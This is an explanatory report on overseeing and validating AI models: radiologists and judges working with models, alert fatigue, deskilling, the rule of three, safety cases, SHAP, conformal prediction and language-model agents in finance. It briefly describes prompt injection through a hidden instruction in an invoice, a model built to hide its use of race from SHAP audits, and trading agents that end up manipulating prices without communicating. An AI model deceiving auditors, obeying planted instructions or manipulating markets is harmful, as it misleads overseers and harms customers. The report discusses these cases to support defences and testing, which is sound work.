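Reviewers can also give a model too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

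The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have reached 0.88. But showing radiologists the predictions didn't improve their average performance, even though it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. They did better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%.

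Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, or odds of 1. If the AI's prediction were independent of the radiologist's judgment, it would triple the odds. But the prediction is based mostly on the same shadow, so it should raise the odds only to 1.2, a chance of 55%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent and gives it full weight arrives at 75%. One who gives it half weight multiplies the odds by √3, or about 1.7, and arrives at 63%. This second radiologist underrates the AI but still raises the estimate too much in response to it.

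### When two are better than one

Other research suggests this result is fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

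It mattered a great deal which one that was. Two tasks from the same set of experiments show the difference:

| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, when people performed better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI performed better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

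This is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval, since firms often adopt a model because it outperforms their staff. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help reviewers, made no significant difference. Most of the tasks were artificial, though, and accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. A benefits officer may be worse than a model at predicting fraud but better at noticing that a family needs help with a form.

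### Alert fatigue

When most alerts are false, people start to ignore them, including the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. At least 95% of the alerts from Epic's newer sepsis model were false.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. False markings could be exhausting, and some doctors found the warning sound especially disturbing.

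Making each alert more informative is a better remedy than raising the threshold, which would miss more cases. The Johns Hopkins system TREWS did this: it alerted only after a sign of organ trouble appeared. Clinicians evaluated most of its alerts, while staff at one health system left most of the Epic model's alerts unacknowledged.

### Judges who overrule the score

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions good reasons to let people overrule a model, including errors in the data and unusual facts about a case. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. Those who outperformed it were apparently better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had.

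In US courts, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment advises judges on whom to release before trial. In one experiment covered by the review, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but they would have made many of the same decisions without it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which giving judges the assessment had little effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

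The same paper summarises Stevenson and Doleac's research on Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. The state didn't get the gains in public safety that the tool's designers had expected.

The judges' leniency is an example of selective overriding, in which people overrule a model more often for some groups than for others. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because the score estimates the risk of another crime, while a judge may also think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. Selective overriding would be much harder to defend if the groups differed by race. *Man and machine* reports that research on judges' departures from an algorithm found longer sentences for Black people, and suggests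 that the judges' own bias may be the cause.

Suppose a tool recommends jail for 100 people in each of two groups, and its scores are equally accurate for both. If judges override the tool and release 30 people from the first group and 10 from the second, 70 people in the first group go to jail, compared with 90 in the second. Testing the tool for fairness would not reveal this disparity. To detect it, a court would have to record every override and compare the groups.

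### Losing the skill

A reviewer who relies on a model for long enough may become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software, which was used on some days and not on others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

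Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent looking for polyps as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect how many they find.

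Another result from the study makes the cause harder to identify. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance. If it was real, either the AI didn't make up for the attention the doctors had lost, or the patients and the workload had changed.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

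| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The study found no lasting gain or loss of skill in either group, though some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), based on 4,712 examinations at one centre over three years, also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI.

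The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. This seems the best explanation so far, but even a temporary loss would matter if the software failed during a busy week.

### False reassurance, and reviews that work

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse because an agency can defend a faulty model by saying that an official has the last word. Nobody then has to fix the model or ask whether the agency should be using it. Green told the Financial Times that one practical reason oversight fails is that overseers have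 many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

The experiments support Green's first claim where reviewers are rushed, inexperienced or working from the same information as the model. They provide less evidence for the second, which concerns how agencies behave, but it is plausible because an agency that believes its officials will catch errors has less reason to look for them. An agency could answer the objection by testing its reviewers together with the model before relying on either.

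One way to improve on a simple request for approval is to add a second reader. If two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of cancers get past both, but the figure stays at 20% if the second radiologist just copies the first. The MASAI trial supports using AI to decide which mammograms need a second reader, at least in a programme with trained radiologists and time to read the riskiest cases twice.

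Another approach is to show the model's output only after the reviewer has made a first judgement. Recording that judgement makes the model's influence visible, but there is little evidence so far that it makes the final decision more accurate. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* tested this approach with trainee radiologists reading mammograms. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Agarwal and colleagues also had 35 of their radiologists judge each case before seeing the AI's prediction, and the study as a whole found no average gain from AI assistance.

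The third approach is to let the model decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people. Agarwal and colleagues calculate from experimental data, not a hospital trial, that most of their cases would be best decided by either the AI or a radiologist alone. The radiologist would often do better without seeing the AI's prediction, because uncertain predictions made radiologists' decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance, and the combined result was too imprecise to show a benefit.

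Dividing the work this way also depends on the model being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. After a distribution shift, it may be confident in wrong answers, and then the cases that most need human review don't get it. A hospital or agency can guard against this by also sending reviewers a random sample of the cases where the model is confident.

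## What evidence can show that a model is reliable enough?

Human reviewers miss too many errors to make up for a model of unknown reliability, so an organisation also needs evidence of how often the model fails. It can test the model many times and count the failures, but confirming the low failure rates that safety often requires takes more tests than most organisations can run.

### The rule of three

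Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, on cases that represent the ones it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on *p*, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a disaster can only rule out a disaster rate above 6%.

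| Claim about the failure rate | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 tests. Even a model that fails only once in 5,000 cases on average has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests.

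Only relevant cases count towards *n*. In Copenhagen, a model analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls processed over 16 months were confirmed cardiac arrests, and that the model missed 15% of them. At 1,110 arrests every 16 months, it would take more than three and a half years to collect the 3,000 needed to show that a model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, and the model would have to detect every one.

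### When clean tests mislead

Test results are often not independent, because failures tend to cluster. A faulty sensor can cause a hundred wrong outputs in a row, and a model that performs poorly on one regional accent will make errors with many callers who have it.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model of clustering in which each failure has a probability λ of being followed by another. A system that fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row if its failures are independent. If λ is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average and the same system has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000, so those tests provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent ones.

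In the extreme case, λ is 100% and the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests, so tests after the first add no information.

Salako and Zhao also calculate how confident a cautious assessor should be if there is a 5% chance that failures cluster. The assessor's confidence rises with the first clean tests, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean record increasingly suggests that the tests can't reveal the system's faults. This calculation assumes the worst kind of clustering that fits the assessor's doubts, so confidence needn't fall in practice. But the assessor needs some reason besides the clean record to believe that the tests could have found a fault.

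A few early failures are, surprisingly, one such reason. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that they rule out the extreme case and make it less likely that the program generating the tests systematically avoids the inputs that cause failures.

The other condition, that tests represent real use, fails whenever there is a distribution shift. Retraining also makes a failure-free record out of date. Engineers can sometimes argue that a change to conventional software affects only one function, but *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that retraining can change a model's behaviour on every input. A model's output can also change abruptly between two similar inputs, so passing tests on both is weak evidence about the inputs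 between them.

For these reasons, Adelard considers testing alone very unlikely to give enough confidence in an AI component for nuclear use. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about self-driving cars. Test results can be combined with other evidence, but to show an extremely low failure rate, that other evidence must already be very strong.

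Often the better solution is to design the system so that the model doesn't have to be as reliable. Suppose a plant can tolerate a dangerous failure in 1 of every 100,000 cases. If an independent shutdown system stops 99% of the model's dangerous errors, the model itself can fail in 1 of every 1,000. Showing this takes 3,000 tests without a dangerous error, instead of 300,000. Engineers then have to show that the shutdown system does stop 99% of these errors, but if it is simple, they can use established methods such as safety integrity levels.

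### Six kinds of evidence

Some kinds of evidence can support much stronger conclusions than others. In the first five rows of the table, each kind answers a question that the one above leaves open. Surveillance gives weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial, but it is the only kind that continues for as long as the model is in use.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
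|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Accuracy on more cases like the training data | Accuracy anywhere else |
| External validation | Accuracy at another site or in another population | Accuracy on live data at the site that will use the model |
| Silent running | Accuracy on live data there, before anyone sees the output | What staff do with the output |
| Staged release | How staff respond, and how much extra work there is | Whether the model caused any change in results |
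| Randomised trial | The effect of using the model on the outcomes measured | Rare harms, later versions and other settings |
| Surveillance in use | Whether performance lasts, and some rare harms | What would have happened without the model |

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a model scores live cases but staff don't see the scores. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes a Dutch hospital that was running a model this way to predict sepsis in premature babies. Silent running reveals problems with live data, such as blood results that arrive too late to be useful. It also avoids performative effects, since nobody acts on the scores.

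A staged release starts with one ward or branch and expands if the results are good. A ward that volunteers to go first may have unusually keen staff, so comparing it with other wards can mislead. If the hospital chooses the order of the wards at random, the release becomes a kind of randomised trial at little extra cost.

The Copenhagen model shows why accuracy on live data isn't enough. Its sensitivity was 84.1% on recorded calls and 85.0% on live calls, and its specificity was 97.3% and 97.4%, a closer match than most models achieve. It also identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, whose sensitivity was 77.5%.

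Blomberg and colleagues then randomised the calls that the model flagged as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert in half of them, and the software only logged it in the other half. Among confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and dispatchers were no faster with the alerts.

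The alerts may still have helped. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests unaided, so a gain that large was impossible. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. Still, a service that had tested the alerts only in silent running would have expected a much clearer benefit.

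### One safety case, step by step

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence like this, that a system is safe. It breaks that claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor, and offshore oil and gas companies followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). With safety cases, a regulator sets the goals and the company has to show how it meets them.

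Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for assuring learned models. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the assurance argument. The method first considers the harm the whole system could do, then sets requirements for the model.

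Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, planned a safety case for using the Copenhagen system in Wales. Two of them worked for Corti, the company that makes it. University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team interviewed ambulance staff and began the argument. A simplified version, with invented requirements, might look like this:

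| AMLAS stage | What the ambulance service has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The danger is that a dispatcher misses an arrest and nobody starts resuscitation. The model must alert the dispatcher, who decides what to do. |
| 2. Requirements | The model flags at least 80% of arrests, with no more than five false alarms for each real one, in both English and Welsh. |
| 3. Data | The recorded calls include both languages, a range of accents and bad phone lines, with outcomes confirmed from medical records. |
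| 4. Learning | The developers can justify their choice of model and threshold. |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on calls that its developers did not use. |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them in the live control room, and somebody monitors it. |

The Copenhagen results would support part of this case, because the model would meet both numerical requirements in Danish. Its sensitivity was 85%, and it raised about 4.6 false alarms for each real arrest.

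Reliability would be harder to show for calls in Welsh, because few people report cardiac arrests in that language. If the service had only 30 such calls and the model flagged 25, its measured sensitivity would be 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 94%. The service couldn't claim 80% sensitivity on that evidence. It could collect more calls, or tell dispatchers not to rely on the model during calls in Welsh.

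The sixth stage would expose a different problem, which is that the Copenhagen system was down for about a quarter of all calls. If it processes only 75% of cardiac arrest calls and flags 85% of those, it flags about 64% of all cardiac arrest calls. The service would therefore fall short of its requirement at stage 6 even though the model would pass at stage 5.

Even with perfect uptime, the case would need evidence that dispatchers act on the alerts, and the trial didn't provide it. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* criticises methods like AMLAS for not fully addressing how clinicians interact with a model. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, agree that AMLAS must be combined with guidance on the wider system.

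A safety case also has to change after deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that, in clinical use, could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue. The developers hadn't thought of this danger when they designed the tool, so they had to revise their analysis of what could go wrong.

Safety requirements can also improve the model. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS principles to a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis patients. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and retrained the model with a penalty for each. Doctors had made such decisions at 2.2% of the points in the records, and the retrained model recommended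 them at 1.9%. But this comparison used the training data, and no patient received the model's recommended treatment. Some of the doctors' "dangerous" decisions may have been reasonable, since there is no agreed limit for low blood pressure.

### Looking for proof that it is safe

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

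The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with the deaths of 14 people. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and the work had become a paper exercise. The same could happen with AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. A busy team could complete them all without questioning any.

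Habli and colleagues accept this danger, but say that safety cases work when people use them to think about risk and not just to produce a document. That defence is hard to test, because someone could blame any failed safety case on people treating it as paperwork. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

A more practical reply is to make arguing the opposing case part of the process. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses "defeaters", specific reasons why part of an argument might be false, and describes workshops held with defence officials and outside experts to look for them. For the ambulance service, one defeater would be "dispatchers ignore the alerts", and the service would have to answer it with evidence or withdraw the claim. Like bank validation, this depends on effective challenge, so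 the people looking for defeaters should gain nothing from the launch.

### Can explanations show that a model is sound?

Explanation methods are meant to show which facts led to a prediction. SHAP, one of the most popular, takes the difference between a model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and attributes part of that difference to each fact about the person.

Suppose a credit model predicts a 5% risk of default on average and 13% for an applicant with a missed payment and heavy debts. It predicts 9% when given only the missed payment and 7% when given only the debts. Adding the missed payment first raises the predicted risk by 4 points, and adding it second raises it by 6, so SHAP assigns it the average, 5 points. The debts get 3 points by the same method, and the two add up to the full difference of 8 points. With more facts, SHAP averages over every possible order,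 or approximates that average.

This can help find faults. For the pneumonia model, it would probably have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could have asked why.

SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, but it doesn't show whether that input causes the outcome. Festor and colleagues used it to study when doctors gave the maximum dose of blood-pressure drugs to patients whose blood pressure was already high. High urine output was associated with this decision, but it may have been a result of the high blood pressure rather than a reason for the dose. A rejected borrower could be misled in the same way, because changing the fact with the largest SHAP value won't necessarily make them more likely to repay.

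The calculation can also mislead people about the model itself. To estimate a prediction without some facts, common versions of SHAP fill the gaps with values from other people's records. This can create records of impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that used race to classify real people but not when it detected such artificial records. SHAP's explanations could then hide the model's use of race. Because a dishonest developer could do the same, an auditor can't rely on SHAP alone to clear a model of discrimination.

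The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models that people can read, rather than explain unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation of an unreadable model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. She also argues that when the data are meaningful facts in a table, readable models are often about as accurate as unreadable ones. The editable pneumonia model supports this, as it matched the accuracy of less readable methods.

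The argument is weaker for images and sound, where a single pixel or moment means little on its own. Even with tabular data, a small loss of accuracy can affect many people, as in the comparison of US credit models. People also don't always catch mistakes in a model they can read. In experiments on predicting apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

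For a lender using tables of data, a readable model still seems the sensible starting point, and the lender should have to justify anything more complex. Emergency calls are different because a dispatcher has little time to read explanations when someone's heart has stopped. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the Copenhagen model gave dispatchers no reasons for its alerts. Trials of how dispatchers respond to the alerts would be more useful there than better explanations.

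### A guarantee with a condition

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into ranges that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. It works with any model, however complex.

Suppose a company wants 90% ranges for its house-price forecasts. It takes 99 sales that it didn't use for training and sorts the model's errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is $40,000, the range for the next house is the forecast plus or minus $40,000. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old errors and itself, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. In general, with *n* past errors, the company uses the one in this position, rounded up:

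position = (*n* + 1) × chosen coverage

The guarantee depends on the data being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. This condition fails when the market has just turned. If the errors follow a bell curve and their typical size doubles, the 90% range will contain the true price only about 59% of the time, and the company cannot tell this from the range itself. Some newer versions widen the range after a series of misses. This could work for electricity demand, where the actual figure is known the next day, but would have been too slow for Zillow.

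The guarantee also holds only on average. If one group makes up four fifths of customers, a method could cover 95% of cases in that group and 70% in the rest, and still reach 90% overall. The company can calculate separate ranges for each group if it has enough data. If the model is poor, the ranges will still meet the guarantee but will be too wide to be useful.

### What three traditions ask for

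Banks, device makers and industrial engineers each have their own way of deciding whether a model or system is reliable enough:

| | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Bank validation | Independent experts check the design and compare predictions with outcomes | The bank monitors the model and repeats the comparison |
| US device authorisation | The maker usually shows that its product is as safe and effective as an older one | The maker reports serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and seeks approval for major changes |
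| Industrial safety engineering | Engineers identify hazards, set tolerable failure rates and add independent protection | The company tests the safety functions regularly and investigates incidents |

Device makers have to follow their rules, while SR 26-2, the US guidance for banks, isn't binding.

Banks are strongest at checking predictions against outcomes, but they could also, like the engineers, ask how much damage a model could do if all its predictions were wrong at once. They could run more randomised trials too, as the car lender did.

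Device regulators could borrow continuing outcomes analysis from banks to find more failures before a recall. Industrial companies could use silent running, as hospitals do, to test a model on a plant's live data without letting it control anything. They could also keep an inventory of their models, as banks do, which would help them trace a model's part in an accident.

According to Adelard, the UK nuclear industry already justifies computer-based systems with two kinds of evidence, called production excellence and independent confidence-building. The developer has to show good practice from specification to commissioning, and a separate team has to assess whether the system is fit for its purpose. Both are difficult for learned models because good practice is still changing and independent assessors can often do little more than test the model from the outside.

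This also limits the value of a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. To get one, a company must satisfy an outside auditor that it has a working system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and regular reviews. The certificate covers only the parts of the business named in its scope.

Certification is reasonable evidence that a supplier is organised enough to find and fix problems. But the standard sets no minimum sensitivity, and the auditor doesn't test whether a model works at a particular hospital, so a certified company could still sell a poor sepsis model. A hospital should check that the certificate covers the team that built the model. It should also ask for an external validation and a trial period in which the model runs on the hospital's own patients without its output being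 used in their care.

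## What changes when language models and agents do the work?

A sepsis model does one job, and each of its alerts is either right or wrong. A hospital can therefore test it on past patients, count the errors and expect similar results until conditions change. A language model writes text in answer to almost any request, and an agent built on one can also send emails, edit records or move money, so several of the assumptions behind ordinary validation no longer hold.

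Regulated firms have responded mainly by limiting what agents may do. In the 2026 UK survey, 80% of the financial firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy.

### No single task, no single right answer

Suppose a bank's assistant handles 200 kinds of request, from lost cards to mortgage arrears. By the rule of three, the bank needs 300 tests without a failure to show that the assistant fails less than 1% of the time on one kind, so it needs 60,000 to cover them all. Good answers about lost cards are weak evidence that the assistant will answer well about arrears, and customers will also ask things that aren't on the list.

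Free text is also harder to score. A summary of a patient's record can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an allergy. Somebody has to judge each answer, and because people are slow and expensive, developers often use a second language model as the judge. The judge makes mistakes too:

measured error rate = true error rate × judge's sensitivity + (1 − true error rate) × judge's false-alarm rate

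If 5% of summaries contain a serious error, and the judge catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, the measured error rate is 8.75%. If a new version cuts the true rate to 2%, the measured rate falls only to 6.5%, so a 60% reduction looks like one of about 26%. The hospital can correct for this only if experts have checked enough of the judge's verdicts to know how often it is wrong.

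### Different answers to the same question

A credit model gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so one correct answer doesn't show that it will answer the same question correctly again. If a model gets a question wrong 10% of the time, a single test misses the problem nine times out of ten. Asking the question 20 times gives an 88% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, but costs 20 times as much.

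The supplier may then change the model. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's FCA, counts more than 20 leading models released between late 2025 and July 2026. A bank that validated an assistant in March may be using a different model by June, which the March tests did not cover. The bank can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, but the supplier probably won't do so forever. The bank therefore needs test questions it can rerun after each change, including some the supplier has never seen.

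### Instructions hidden in documents

A credit model treats an application purely as data. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, for example by hiding an instruction in an invoice to make an agent pay a different account.

Ordinary tests estimate how often a model fails on typical cases, but an attacker searches for the cases where it fails. If a filter blocks 99% of hidden instructions, an attacker who hides one in each of 200 invoices has an 87% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent.

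A better protection is to limit what the agent can do after it has been fooled. If its software can pay only suppliers that staff have already approved, text in an invoice cannot make it send money to a new account. It might still pay an approved supplier twice, so the bank also needs to limit payment amounts.

### Twenty steps

An agent that arranges a refund might look up the customer, read the complaint, check the policy, calculate the amount and issue the payment. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is the accuracy per step multiplied by itself once for each step:

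| Steps | 98% accuracy per step | 99.5% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |

To complete 95% of 20-step tasks without an error, the agent would need to be right 99.7% of the time at each step.

The table can be too pessimistic because real errors are seldom independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors on four fifths of its tasks but is only 90% accurate per step on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it completes about 82% of 20-step tasks without an error, compared with 67% in the table. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake. A firm should therefore measure how often the agent completes whole tasks and identify the kinds of task on which it fails most often.

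Human approval is most useful just before an irreversible step. If an agent handles a customer's complaint, a reviewer who sees only the resulting refund may not notice that the agent misread the complaint earlier, because the later steps are consistent with the misreading.

### How far financial firms let agents act

DIGIT breaks down the UK survey by what firms allow. A firm with several agents can appear in more than one row:

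| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms, since 105 answered these questions. The most common agents help staff with office work or write code. About 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% expected to within a year. At most 9% expected to use them by then to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

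JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. Much of the difference from the UK figure of 2% probably comes from what "autonomy" means. An agent that files a support ticket by itself is autonomous in a sense, and 58% of the UK firms with agents let them act within fixed rules. A global survey summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon found that only about 21% of financial firms had moved beyond pilots with agents. The UK figure is the most informative about large risks because it refers to a defined level of independence, but it was self-reported by a small group of volunteers.

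Firms still need to monitor agents whose autonomy is limited. Of the UK firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or principles, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. A firm that does neither might not notice the effects of a supplier's update until customers complain.

In trading, agents can also interact in harmful ways that no test of a single agent can detect. The Chinese summary describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school in which trading programs repeatedly reacted to one another and could end up manipulating prices without communicating. The Bank of England has also warned that agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Firms or regulators looking for such effects would have to test many agents together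 in a simulated market, and the results would depend on how well the simulation matched the real market.

### Drafts for doctors, officials and engineers

In hospitals, note-writing assistants listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. If 5% of drafts contained a serious error and doctors caught 80% of those, a doctor who sees 100 patients a week would sign about one seriously wrong note a week.

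A hospital can give the assistant to randomly chosen doctors and learn within weeks how much time it saves. Measuring the harm takes more work, because someone has to compare signed notes with recordings of the consultations. They also have to check notes that doctors wrote unaided, since those contain errors too.

Diagnosis by language model is harder to evaluate. In a simulated case, the model can ask questions and order tests, and it gets the results from the case file. A high score shows that the model can reach a known diagnosis from accurate information, but not what happens when a patient forgets a symptom, a blood sample goes missing or a scan has a three-week wait.

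Collections of difficult cases also contain few people with nothing seriously wrong. If one in 100 patients with a headache has a dangerous condition, and a model sends 10% of the others for a scan, it orders about ten unnecessary scans for each dangerous case. A test set of only ill patients can't measure how many unnecessary scans a model would order. Such a test also leaves out the doctor, who may follow the model's wrong suggestion. Physicians did so in the trial that gave some of them ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors.

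Government agencies use similar tools, from the Department of Veterans Affairs' record summariser to general chatbots. These tools are hard to track in an inventory that lists AI by use. An assistant that only helps staff write emails needs few safeguards, but if an official starts using it to summarise the evidence about someone's benefit claim, the agency's inventory may not show the change.

A language model that only answers questions, with no access to the controls, can still weaken a safety system in a power station or refinery. Suppose an engineer asks how often to test a shutdown valve, and the model answers "every three years" when the manual requires a test every year. As in the earlier valve example, following that answer would triple the chance that the valve fails when needed. The engineer has to take the figure from the manual, so a tool that opens the right page is safer than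 one that only gives the answer.

### What US bank examiners look at

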